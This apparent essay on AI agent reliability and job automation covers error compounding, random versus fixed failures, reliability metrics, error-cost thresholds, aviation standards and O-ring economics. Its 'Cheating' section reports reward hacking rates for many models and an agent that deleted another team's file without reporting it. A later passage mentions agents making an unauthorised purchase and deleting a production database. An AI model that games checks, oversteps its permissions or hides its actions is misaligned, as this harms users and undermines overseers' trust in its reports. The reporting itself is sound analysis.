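Human minutes may also be the wrong unit for measuring an agent's failure rate. Nguyen and Fithian refitted results for 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks with a curve that could bend, and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Over that range, an agent would appear to have almost no hazard, however many steps it took. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. Their curve also predicted results on unseen task families better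 than a METR-style curve on all 12 of their measures. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but they see no reason to expect longer tasks to follow the pattern of the current ones.

Variation in difficulty between tasks makes the 80% horizon hard to pin down. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis posted on a forum in 2026, estimated a separate difficulty for every task. It put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon at 21 minutes on tasks of average difficulty for their length, but at less than one minute on tasks picked at random. The second figure is the relevant one for an employer who gives an agent whatever work comes in, but it may be too low. A statistician who works with METR replied that a similar statistical model had given 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's, and suggested that the post had counted noise in the estimated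 human times as real variation in difficulty.

The gap between humans and agents is therefore hard to interpret. The human value of 0.37 could reflect good error correction or, equally, a mix of stronger and weaker people on easier and harder tasks. METR has also said that its human testers often failed for reasons unrelated to the task.

None of this rules out that agents fail less often as a task goes on. A programmer who has spent an hour learning a codebase makes fewer wrong guesses about it, and an agent might too. Finding out requires examining the steps within individual runs, because success rates on whole tasks can't show whether this happens.

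### When one error leads to another

Rahman, Kim and colleagues analysed 2,518 agent runs in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026). In the software engineering and computer-use runs, every step was labelled correct or incorrect. In software engineering, 3.0% of steps were wrong after a correct step, compared with 40.4% after a wrong one. In computer use, where agents worked through a text terminal, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

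An error is more than ten times as likely after a wrong step as after a correct one, but the first error may not cause the second. It may just be a sign that the agent is on a hard task. These rates pool many runs, so the caution about mixtures applies here too. Suppose the agent gets 1% of its steps wrong in 92% of runs, and half of them wrong in the other 8% because the task is so unsuitable. Suppose also that no error influences another. Pooling runs of equal length would then give an error rate of 3.1% after a correct step and 40.8% after a wrong one, almost exactly the software figures.

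Other evidence suggests that errors do cause further errors. Rahman and colleagues had AI judges decide whether each mistake was new or followed from an earlier one. The share judged new fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third, though two judges agreed only moderately on which mistakes were new. Sinha and colleagues provide the best causal evidence. When they planted mistakes in the history shown to models without reasoning, the models made more mistakes afterward. The researchers controlled the earlier mistakes, so a harder task can't explain the increase. Even with an error-free history, the models did somewhat worse at turn 100 than at turn 1, so the length of the run also did some harm.

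Reasoning models can largely ignore earlier errors in their context, but on real work a mistake also changes the environment the agent is working in. If an agent deletes a file or installs the wrong version of a library, the next steps become harder for any model.

The damage an early mistake does depends on the agent's environment. After a first mistake, agents in the study by Rahman and colleagues still solved the task in 72% of software runs but only 19% of computer-use runs. In 76% of cases, the software agents' own reasoning missed the mistake, but failing tests and error messages exposed it. Computer-use agents usually noticed that something was wrong but couldn't fix it. An agent that makes more mistakes can therefore be more likely to finish than one that makes fewer, if it gets better feedback.

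Two other studies from 2026 argue that agents get worse as a task goes on, but their evidence is weaker than it looks. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) ran nine mostly older or small models on synthetic tasks such as keeping account balances up to date. On long tasks, step accuracy fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 44% in the last third. Mittal interprets this as a rising hazard rate, but the hazard rate is the chance of an error at a given step when there have been none before. If one wrong balance makes all later balances wrong, step accuracy will fall even if that chance stays constant. For example, if the chance is 5% at each step and the agent never recovers, accuracy averages 76% over the first ten steps of a 30-step task and 27% over the last ten.

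Mittal's data on whole tasks fit a constant failure rate fairly well. A p^n curve was the best of three candidates in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task type, and in most of the others success stayed high and then dropped sharply. Tasks of one synthetic type are much more alike than METR's tasks, so this is roughly what one would expect if differences between tasks explain much of the falling hazard rate in METR's data. Mittal also tested whether long histories caused the decline in success, and found that trimming them made success fall faster with task length.

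Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested ten open models on 396 tasks and concluded in *Beyond pass@1* that success decays faster than independent errors would predict. Their example is Qwen3 30B, which completed 75.8% of short tasks. If long tasks are treated as four times the length, the model should complete 0.758^4, or 33%, of them, but it completed 22%. By the same calculation, however, eight of the ten models did better on long tasks than predicted. Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model, for example, scored 63% against a prediction of 30%. Average success was also about the same on tasks of 30 to 120 minutes as on longer ones. One reason may be that the time a task takes a person is a poor guide to the number of steps it involves. Khanal and colleagues found that document tasks taking a person 45 to 60 minutes might need only four to eight tool calls, while software tasks of similar length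 needed 15 to 25.

### What is left of the per-step rate

The hazard rate can fall across tasks even if errors lead to more errors within a run. The hazard rate describes runs that have not yet failed, while the 40.4% describes runs just after an error. An agent that has survived the first hour is probably on a task that suits it, while one that has just made a mistake probably isn't, and may also have made its task harder. In both cases, the run so far helps predict what comes next, but using p^n means assuming that it never does.

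Ignoring the way errors cluster can make an agent look less reliable than it is. If errors follow the pattern that Rahman and colleagues found in software work, the agent gets about 4.8% of its steps wrong in the long run. At that rate, p^n gives a 25% chance of completing 28 steps, the average length of their software runs, without a mistake. But because errors cluster, an agent that has made no mistakes so far has only a 3.0% chance of making one at the next step, so its chance of completing all 28 without a mistake is about 43%.

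Averaging over different models and tasks is much more misleading. Mittal reports a mean per-step success rate of 61% and projects 42% success on eight-step tasks. An agent with a 61% success rate on every step would complete only about 2% of such tasks. The two figures are compatible only if the projection averages separate curves for many models and tasks. Most of the successes would then come from models and tasks with per-step rates near 100%, far above the 61% mean.

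These distortions are worst at high reliability, the range that matters for the threshold claim. The imaginary agent with risky and safe tasks has a 50% horizon of four and a half hours but a 99% horizon of under two minutes. Making it perfect on the safe tasks would lengthen the 99% horizon by less than two seconds, because nearly all the failures come from the risky ones. Halving its failure rate on the risky tasks would roughly double the 99% horizon. But an employer who could tell the two kinds apart in advance could immediately hand over safe tasks of up to an hour at 99% reliability, without any improvement in the agent. Reaching a 99% horizon of an hour through better models alone would take about three years if the horizon doubled every seven months.

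## Are failures random slips or fixed weaknesses?

Sorting safe tasks from risky ones helps only if the same tasks stay safe from one attempt to the next. Suppose two agents each get 90% of an accounting firm's tasks right. One always fails the same 10%, perhaps the tasks involving foreign tax. The other can do every task but fails at random 10% of the time. A benchmark that runs each task once gives both agents the same score.

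Running each task several times tells them apart. Researchers summarise the results with two measures: pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If each attempt at a task independently succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

and an agent's score is the average over all tasks. (The second formula resembles p^n, but n counts the steps within one attempt, while k counts attempts at the whole task.)

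| | Always fails the same tenth | Slips at random |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One attempt succeeds | 90% | 90% |
| At least one of five succeeds (pass@5) | 90% | 99.999% |
| All five succeed (pass^5) | 90% | 59% |
| A majority of three succeeds | 90% | 97% |

The two agents need different remedies. Retrying and voting reduce random slips in any field, even when nobody knows what the agent tends to get wrong. For the agent that can't handle foreign tax, the developers have to train it on foreign tax or give it a tool that does the job, or the firm has to keep those tasks away from it.

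Random slips therefore support the threshold claim better, since one general fix could raise success in many occupations at once. Fixed weaknesses fit the domain-by-domain view better, because somebody has to find them, but they fit it only roughly, since some weaknesses affect many domains. An agent that always misreads long tables would fail in accountancy, logistics and medicine, and a single improvement to the model might fix the problem in all three.

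An agent with a fixed weakness may be more useful to an employer than one that fails at random. If the firm knows which tenth of the work the agent gets wrong, it can give the agent the rest immediately and see no errors. An agent that fails at random could get any tax return wrong. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical airline agent that approves a refund request on three attempts out of five and denies the identical request on the other two. Customers in the same position would get different answers, which could damage the airline's reputation and perhaps lead to lawsuits.

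### What repeated runs show

Real agents fall somewhere between these extremes. METR examined GPT-5's results on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, a range that includes GPT-5's 50% time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of succeeding on each run of every task, six runs (METR's usual number) would all end the same way on only about 3% of tasks.

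So a 50% time horizon doesn't mean that a model has a 50% chance of completing each task. If a program could recognise a correct result, letting GPT-5 try repeatedly would raise its success from about half of these tasks to about two-thirds. Completing the remaining third would require a better model or better tools. Voting among the attempts would help less, because it lowers the success rate on tasks that GPT-5 usually gets wrong.

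Six runs are too few to show that an agent can do a task reliably or can't do it at all, though. An agent with a 90% chance of success on a task will pass all six runs 53% of the time. The tasks that GPT-5 passed in all six runs probably include some like that, and a 10% failure rate is far too high for most work that nobody checks. Distinguishing a 99% success rate from a 99.9% one would take hundreds or thousands of runs.

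METR gives this breakdown only for GPT-5, although by May 2026 it had measured newer models, including an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The pattern is probably not unique to GPT-5, because in most of the sets of repeated runs that Nguyen and Fithian examined, the runs also either all succeeded or all failed. The best evidence on newer models comes from the Princeton group that published *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*.

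### Twelve measurements of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues looked at how aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries think about reliability. They found four recurring concerns and turned them into twelve metrics for agents.

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| | Mix of actions | Whether runs use the same kinds of action |
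| | Order of actions | Whether runs take those actions in the same order |
| | Resources | How much cost and time vary between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | How much accuracy survives when tools fail |
| | Environment | How much survives changes to data formats and tool names |
| | Prompt | How much survives a rewording of the instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether tasks given 80% confidence succeed 80% of the time |
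| | Discrimination | How often a success gets higher confidence than a failure |
| | Brier score | The squared gap between confidence and result |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| | Harm severity | How bad the violations are when they happen |

The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and the Brier score. It excludes safety because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic damage the other 1% could still have a high average.

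The study tested agents on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent talks to a customer and changes bookings or issues refunds. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the final version of the study uses the other 26.

Each agent attempted every task five times. Where possible, the researchers turned off the random sampling of the model's output, leaving only small differences in how the provider's computers ran the model. They also had another model reword each task in five ways, made tools and logins fail 20% of the time, and changed date formats and the names of data fields. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

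The first version, from February 2026, covered 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released over 18 months. Rabanser and colleagues reported that accuracy had improved substantially but reliability only modestly, with all three companies at about the same level. The final version covers 15 models released over 24 months, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The new models were clearly more accurate than their predecessors, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA. Reliability on τ-bench rose a little. The study's online dashboard, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, lists no newer models.

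### How much of the failure is random?

The first version reported outcome consistency of 30% to 75%. Four readers independently pointed out that any task with mixed results had mistakenly scored zero, whether the agent succeeded four times out of five or only twice. The published range is therefore, in effect, the share of tasks on which all five runs ended the same way. That share is still informative, because an agent with an even chance of success on every task would get five identical outcomes only 6% of the time.

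The corrected metric gives each task a score of

(2p̂ − 1)^2

where p̂ is the share of its runs that succeeded. Five successes or five failures score 1, a four-to-one split scores 0.36 and a three-to-two split scores 0.04. The 15 agents now average between 0.55 and 0.87. Most of the apparent improvement comes from the new formula.

We can use the corrected scores to estimate how fixed the failures are. An agent with an 80% chance of success on every task would average about 0.49 over five runs, and one that always failed the same fifth of tasks would score 1. The tracker's most accurate agent succeeds 80% of the time and scores 0.85, about 70% of the way from purely random slips to purely fixed weaknesses. By the same calculation, the four most accurate agents are 64% to 76% of the way, and the other eleven 44% to 66%. (This assumes that the tracker weights the two benchmarks equally, and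 with only 26 τ-bench tasks the figures are rough.)

So the most accurate agents mostly fail on the same tasks each time. If that continues as models improve, retrying and voting will fix a shrinking share of the remaining failures. This pattern would also fit Chen's finding that many different models all fail some of the same mathematics problems.

Some of these fixed failures come from faults in the software or the benchmark rather than the model. The Princeton researchers discovered that their agent failed every GAIA task with an Excel spreadsheet because a software component was missing. In the data, this would look like an inability to read spreadsheets, but installing the component fixed it. Wrong answer keys can also make an agent fail a task every time. Removing the 24 faulty τ-bench tasks raised every agent's accuracy significantly, but it didn't reliably raise consistency, presumably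 because failing a task every time also counts as consistent.

Other failures look random or fixed depending on what the experimenter keeps constant. Rewording a task without changing its meaning lowered accuracy for many models. On the tracker, agents kept 76% to 96% of their normal accuracy when the wording changed. An agent that handles "cancel my subscription" but not "end my plan" has a fixed weakness, but the failures will seem random to a company that can't control how its customers write. Repeating the request in the customer's own words wouldn't help, though trying several different wordings might.

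Technical faults did much less damage. Twelve of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their accuracy when tools failed, usually because they retried or found another way. Rabanser and colleagues find this counterintuitive, since a broken tool would seem a bigger obstacle than a change of phrasing. One explanation is that a failed tool returns an error message, while nothing alerts an agent that has misread an instruction. The study also tested only some of the faults that occur in practice. It didn't test what happens when a company moves its databases or replaces the interfaces between its systems.

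Agents varied in how they worked as well as in whether they succeeded. They tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones and sometimes less so. The researchers attribute this to larger models having more ways to approach a task. Models that reason before answering were generally more reliable, but again their accuracy had improved more than their reliability.

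### Whether agents know which tasks they will fail

A fixed weakness is easy to work around only if someone can tell when it applies. One option is to ask the agent, but the results depend on which kind of self-knowledge the employer needs.

Calibration has improved a lot, especially in Claude models. An agent that is 80% confident on each of a hundred tasks and gets 80 right is well calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which 20 to check. Identifying those takes discrimination, which has improved unevenly. The tracker scores discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen success got higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing scores 0.5. The agents score between 0.54 and 0.75, and the most accurate one scores 0.54. On τ-bench, for most models, sending the least confident results to a person would have worked little better than picking results at random. Only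 Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. On GAIA, most models could flag their failures to some extent, but newer models were not noticeably better at it, and a few of the latest were worse.

Partial automation is harder when an agent can't be trusted to flag the cases it gets wrong. If an accounting firm's agent fails on foreign tax cases, the firm has to find those cases itself, for instance by recording which kinds of task went wrong in the past. That works when the failures fall into a category people recognise. If they depend on quirks in a document's wording or layout, the firm may have to check everything, even though the agent fails on the same documents every time.

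However, asking agents to rate themselves is a limited test. A review on PREreview, a site where researchers comment on preprints, notes that these ratings change with the wording of the question and that there are better ways to estimate uncertainty. Rabanser and colleagues reply in the final version that those methods are impractical for most customers because they need access to a model's internals, labelled examples or a second model to act as judge. That is a fair reply for an office buying an agent off the shelf, but a large company that processes the same kind of claim thousands of times a week could collect the labelled examples and train its own model to predict when the agent will be wrong.

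### Would enough accuracy make the rest irrelevant?

Rabanser and colleagues give three reasons why they could be wrong to expect reliability to remain a barrier. One is that their choice of metrics is partly subjective. They chose the metrics before running the experiments so that the results couldn't influence the choice, but other metrics might lead to a different conclusion. If some of the metrics overlap, a possibility raised in the PREreview comment, the overall score would count the same property twice.

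The reliability metrics are also less independent of accuracy than they are meant to be. An agent that always reports 100% confidence gets a predictability score exactly equal to its accuracy. An agent that fails every task is perfectly consistent, which raises the reliability scores of weak agents. The tracker's agents range from 17% to 80% in accuracy but only from 0.69 to 0.87 in overall reliability. This narrower range is weak evidence that reliability has stagnated, because a score that starts at 0.69 has little room to rise. The six most reliable agents are also the six most accurate. The individual metrics give stronger evidence of a gap between accuracy and reliability, particularly discrimination, on which the most accurate agent scores close to chance.

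Rabanser and colleagues also argue that in high-stakes autonomous work, the pattern of an agent's failures stops mattering only at three to five nines of accuracy (99.9% to 99.999%), which they doubt agents will reach. An agent that is right 99% of the time would therefore not be accurate enough for employers to ignore how unpredictable the other 1% is. They concede that a perfectly accurate agent would be perfectly reliable, but say that current models are far from perfect on realistic benchmarks and that researchers will keep making harder benchmarks as models improve.

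The last of these points is weak as a prediction about jobs, because researchers deliberately make benchmarks harder, while refund requests don't get harder when a better model comes out. An agent could therefore approach perfect accuracy at refunds while the average score on the newest benchmark stays at 60%, and the objection would then be right for that job.

Near that limit, how much the pattern of failure matters depends on what the employer wants to do. At 99.9% accuracy, the two imaginary agents are almost equally consistent. The one with fixed weaknesses succeeds on all five attempts for 99.9% of tasks, and the one that slips at random does so for 99.5%. But taking the majority result of three attempts would raise the accuracy of the agent that slips at random to 99.9997%, and leave the other at 99.9%. An employer can therefore make random failures much rarer by running the agent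 three times, but to get the same improvement when failures are fixed, the employer has to find the one task in a thousand that the agent fails and work out why.

The third reason is that reliability might be improving fast enough in absolute terms, even if accuracy is improving faster. Extending the straight-line trend in the first version of the study would bring agents to 100% reliability in about three years. Rabanser and colleagues don't believe the line will stay straight, because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. This is plausible, and a steadily growing time horizon would imply roughly the same. But anyone forecasting automation also needs to know how long each of these steps takes, and two benchmarks, with one agent design for each, are too little evidence to settle that.

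### Cheating

An agent can also pass the check without doing the job, which researchers call reward hacking. This differs from a slip because the agent may be capable of doing the job properly. Undetected reward hacking inflates accuracy figures because it counts as success. METR has people review suspicious runs and corrects the scores of those runs before it calculates a time horizon.

The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. One of the tracker's benchmarks measures how often 20 models cheat in 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. Two of Google's Gemini 4 models, also released in December, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates of 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and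 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one case, an agent supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

The margins of error are wide. For Claude Opus 5.5, which also cheated in 4.1% of runs, the range is 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of the best few models could easily change. The gap between the best and worst models is far too large to be noise. Cheating rates differ more than tenfold among frontier models from the same few months, which suggests that cheating depends heavily on how a company trains its models and won't disappear just because models become more capable.

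It also means that an employer can't infer an agent's honesty from its accuracy. Voting may not help either, because copies of a model that all find the same loophole will agree. And an average cheating rate, like an average success rate, doesn't show whether failures are random or fixed. A model that cheats in 8% of runs might always cheat in two of the 25 scenarios, or it might have an 8% chance of cheating in each one. In the first case, closing two loopholes would solve the problem, while in the second someone would have to watch all of the model's work.

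## How reliable must an AI system be to take over a job?

An employer who hands a task to an AI system saves wages but has to bear the cost of its mistakes. Suppose a clerk costs $50 per task, the AI system costs $5, and checking its work costs $25. The employer then saves $20 on each task, not counting mistakes. Handing over the task pays if

AI cost + checking cost + (AI error rate × loss per error)

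is less than the same sum for a person. If a mistake costs the same whoever makes it, this gives

tolerable AI error rate = human error rate + (saving / loss per error)

The saving is what remains after paying for checks, and the error rates count only mistakes that get past them. With a saving of $20, the results are:

| Loss per error | Allowance above the human rate | Tolerable rate if people almost never err | Tolerable rate if people err 1% of the time |
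| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $100 | 20 percentage points | 20% | 21% |
| $10,000 | 0.2 percentage points | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| $1,000,000 | 0.002 percentage points | 0.002% | 1.002% |

The allowance varies 10,000-fold even though the saving is the same in every row. If people almost never err, the AI system must succeed 80% of the time on the cheapest mistakes and 99.998% of the time on the most expensive. If its error rate halved every seven months, going from 80% to 99.998% would take nearly eight years. Cheaper AI wouldn't close much of the gap. A free system that needed no checking would raise the saving to $50, making each allowance only two and a half times larger.

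The range is much narrower if people err 1% of the time in every row. The required success rate then runs from 79% to 99%, and the same system would cover that distance in about two and a half years. A defender of the strong threshold claim could argue that "as reliable as a person" is close to a common threshold. But where each mistake costs $1 million, people presumably err on far fewer than 1% of tasks or work behind safeguards that catch most of their mistakes. Otherwise, the average loss would be $10,000 per task on work that costs $50 in wages, which few employers could afford.

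The loss can also vary enormously within one kind of error. Rabanser and colleagues mention two agents that did things they weren't allowed to do. OpenAI's Operator was asked to find cheap eggs and bought some for $31.43, while Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database.

AI mistakes may cost more than human ones if they get past safeguards designed for people. Suppose people make mistakes on 1% of tasks, each mistake costs $10,000, and an AI system's mistakes cost twice as much. If the system is $20 cheaper per task before counting mistakes, its error rate must fall to 0.6% for the employer to break even.

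### Undoing and checking

An employer can accept more mistakes if they can be corrected, as mistaken refunds often can but leaked medical records cannot. If the employer can correct nine in ten of the $10,000 mistakes for $100 each, the average loss per mistake falls to $1,090, and the allowance rises from 0.2 to 1.8 percentage points.

Checking is worthwhile only if it is a good deal cheaper than doing the work. *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional tasks, compares the quality, speed and cost of work by industry experts and AI models. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) uses its figures to calculate how much time an expert saves by reviewing AI drafts. An expert takes 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a draft, while GPT-5 writes one in about four and a half. So if the expert reviews every draft, GPT-5 can't make the work more than 3.56 times faster, even if all its drafts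 are perfect. If the expert accepts only the 39% of drafts that graders rated better than the expert's own work, and redoes the rest from scratch, the work goes just 1.12 times faster. (The review time is really the time graders took, and the calculation assumes that reviewers catch every bad draft.)

On those figures, reviewing drafts starts to save time once 28% of them are usable. That very low threshold is enough for augmentation, but to automate the task, the employer has to stop reviewing. At $60 an hour, a review costs $109 and redoing the task costs $404. If a bad draft that reaches a client costs $10,000, the employer should stop reviewing only when fewer than about 1.1% of drafts are bad. If it costs $1 million, the limit is 0.011%. The task therefore has separate thresholds for augmentation and automation, and an AI system could spend years between them, doing useful work that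 people still review.

### How often do people get it wrong?

Hospitals have some of the better data on human error, because researchers can follow nurses on their rounds and watch them give drugs. *Drug Administration Errors in Hospital Inpatients*, a systematic review of studies up to 2011, found a median error rate of 10.5%, excluding timing errors. *Drug administration errors in Latin America* reports a median of 9.7% without timing errors and 32% with them.

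A measured error rate can depend more on what counts as an error than on who does the work. In *The impact of a novel medication scanner on administration errors*, observers recorded 69 errors per 100 doses given by nurses when they counted timing errors, and fewer than five when they didn't. An AI system that got 10% of doses wrong could therefore appear far more reliable than the nurses under the first definition, but more than twice as error-prone under the second.

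The reliability a system needs also depends on how severe its errors are. *Evaluation of drug administration errors in a teaching hospital* describes a study in which a pharmacist watched 28 nurses in Paris and found errors other than timing in 7.5% of 1,501 opportunities for error, none of them potentially life-threatening. A machine that got only 2% of doses wrong but occasionally gave a lethal one could easily be worse. To compare the nurses and the machine properly, a hospital would have to multiply the rate of each kind of error by the harm it does and add up the results.

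People also get better tools, which can raise the standard an AI system has to meet. After the hospital in the scanner study introduced bedside scanners to check drugs, the rate of errors other than timing errors fell from 4.8% to 2.6%. The drop could be due to chance, since it was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for differences between drug rounds or staff. If the drop was real, an AI system would have to be compared with nurses who use scanners.

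Driving is at the other extreme. American drivers have about one fatal accident per 100 million miles, or one per three million hours, assuming an average speed of 30 miles an hour. This isn't directly comparable with the nurses' figures, which count every wrong dose, including harmless ones. But "human-level reliability" still means very different numbers in different jobs. For some jobs there is no number. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't consider it feasible to put probabilities on mistakes by flight crews or maintenance workers.

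### Who pays for the mistakes?

An employer counts only the losses it bears. Suppose an AI saves a company $20 per task, and a mistake costs a customer $10,000, of which the company has to pay only $100. The company can accept an error rate up to 20 percentage points higher than a person's before it loses money. If a court made it pay in full, that allowance would shrink to 0.2 points. A change in liability law could therefore change how reliable the AI must be, even if the AI itself stayed the same.

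Liability may be one reason jobs with similar tasks have different prospects. *How to AI?* contrasts a bookkeeping clerk with an accountant, who signs the audit that banks and regulators rely on and is legally liable if it is wrong. According to Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, a 2013 study put the probability of automating accountants and auditors at 94%, yet the US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects their numbers to grow by 5% through 2034. The Bureau expects the number of bookkeeping clerks to fall by 6%. These are projections, and liability can't explain the whole difference, because accountants also interpret tax law for particular clients.

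### What aviation requires

Aviation regulators use several reliability thresholds rather than one. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance on the safety of systems in large aircraft, bases the acceptable failure rate on the worst effect a failure would have.

| Effect of the failure | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour |
| --- | --- |
| Inconvenience only, such as a broken entertainment screen | No limit |
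| Some discomfort, or slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Physical distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

So the required reliability varies a millionfold between systems on a single aircraft, under a single regulator. Given that range, it would be surprising if processing refunds and performing surgery required similar reliability.

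The last row applies to each way that a system can fail, though it is often quoted as aviation's standard for accidents. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the overall goal is less than one accident per 10 million hours, and a typical large aircraft has perhaps 100 failure conditions that could cause one, so each is allowed a hundredth of the total.

Aircraft designers reach one failure in a billion hours by using redundant systems. The FAA tells them to assume that any single part may fail and to make sure that no single failure would be catastrophic. If three independent systems each fail once in 1,000 hours, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. The FAA also makes designers look for common causes that could disable several systems at once. Copies of a language model often make the same mistakes, so they would do badly on that test.

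For AI agents, the closest thing to a general standard is the 99.9% to 99.999% reliability ("three to five nines") that Rabanser and colleagues suggest. This range is their own judgement, not a regulator's requirement. An agent that is 99.999% reliable and does one task an hour would fail on average once every 100,000 hours. In an aircraft, that rate would be acceptable for a failure that causes physical distress, but 10,000 times too high for one that kills several people.

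An employer also has to check that a system is reliable enough. To be 95% confident that an agent succeeds at 99.999% of tasks, the employer would need to see it complete about 300,000 in a row without a failure. A firm of architects would never have that many tasks, though a large payments company might get through them in a morning. Similarly, designers can't test complex systems exhaustively, so the FAA also accepts evidence about how carefully they developed the system.

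### When one weak task spoils the job

So far, each task has had its own costs and its own threshold. But most jobs combine tasks that depend on each other. The economist Michael Kremer built a theory around this after the space shuttle Challenger exploded because of faulty rubber seals called O-rings. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, considers a product that requires n tasks. Leaving out capital, expected output is

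n × B × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

where B is the output per worker if everyone does everything perfectly, and each q is the share of the product's value that survives one task. A q of 95% could mean a 5% chance of ruining the product, or work that always makes it 5% less valuable. This is close to the compounding formula for steps, except that each task has its own q and a mistake can do partial damage.

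If an agent does nine tasks of a ten-task job at 99.9% and the tenth at 50%, the result keeps just under 50% of its value. Making the first nine tasks perfect would add less than half a percentage point, while raising the tenth to 99% would bring the total to 98%. The same improvement to the tenth task is worth about one-seventh as much if the agent does the other nine at 80%. Improvements to an agent can therefore add little value for a long time, until the last weak task improves and the value rises sharply.

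The reliability a task requires also depends on when it comes in the job. Mistakes near the end destroy more work, so the most reliable workers belong there. Kremer gives the example of Rembrandt, whose assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure before he painted the face and hands. By the same logic, an unreliable agent could take over the early stages of a job, where discarding a bad result wastes little work, well before anyone trusts it with the final stages.

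### The last task

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply Kremer's idea to a worker who divides a fixed number of hours among several tasks. When a machine takes over some of them, the worker can spend longer on the rest and do them better. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* goes through a version in which the quality of each task is proportional to the time spent on it. If a firm automates k of n tasks, output rises when

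machine quality / original human quality > ((n − k)/n)^((n − k)/k)

In a ten-task job, a machine that takes over one task needs only 39% of the worker's original quality on that task. The requirement rises to 50% if it takes over five tasks and 77% if it takes over nine. If it takes over all ten, it must match the worker's original quality, because nobody is left to make up for its faults.

The low figures assume that quality keeps rising indefinitely with time, but an error rate can't fall below zero. If the worker does each of ten tasks at 99% reliability, extra time can at best make nine of them perfect, so the machine needs to reach about 90% on the task it takes over. Still, a machine can help with a job at a lower reliability than it would need to replace the worker. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that partial automation can raise workers' incomes, because the remaining human tasks become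 more valuable.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that if AI does 90% of a job, everyone will do the other 10%. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans thinks this may happen where better and cheaper work attracts enough new customers. Otherwise, a law firm, for example, might need fewer lawyers.

Firms also have more reason to automate the last task than the ones before it. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* gives an example in which automating a task costs $10 million. If 19 other tasks remain, the firm still has to employ the worker, but if none remain, it saves the whole wage. A reader of the article inferred that such jobs would disappear very abruptly, because firms would wait until outside developers had automated nearly every task and then pay to automate the last one themselves.

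Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) get similar jumps in a different way in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*. In their model, AI can do several tasks in a row while a person checks only the final result. If the result is wrong, the AI starts the chain again. The expected checking time is the time one check takes divided by the chance that every task in the chain succeeds.

In one example, a worker needs 6 units of time for a hard task and 8 for an easy one, and checking the final result takes 4. The AI succeeds on the easy task with probability α and on the hard one with probability α^11.

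| AI quality (α) | Cheapest arrangement | Worker's time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 0.5 | Worker does both tasks | 14 minutes |
| 0.5 to about 0.92 | AI does the easy task | Falls from 14 to about 10 minutes |
| Above about 0.92 | AI does both, with one check | Falls from about 10 to 4 minutes |

The last eight points of improvement save more time than all the earlier ones combined. Demirer and colleagues call the levels at which the best arrangement changes "reorganization thresholds", so their model does contain the kind of thresholds the strong claim needs, but each workflow has its own. In another of their examples, the AI succeeds 70% of the time on two tasks and 30% of the time on two others. The firm should give the two easier tasks to the AI if they are next to each other, but it shouldn't use AI at all if a harder task separates them, even though the AI and the four tasks are the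 same in both cases.

The model favours AI by assuming that the final check catches every failure and that each new attempt has an independent chance of success. An agent that always fails the same task would never complete it, however many times it tried. In data on how people use AI, Demirer and colleagues found that the tasks AI does are next to each other more often than chance would predict, and that AI is more likely to do a task when it also does the tasks around it. These findings are some evidence for their theory, but they don't show that firms have crossed any thresholds.

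### Weak links across the economy

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply a related idea to whole economies. Their tasks differ in how much of each gets done, not in how often it goes wrong. Total output is

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

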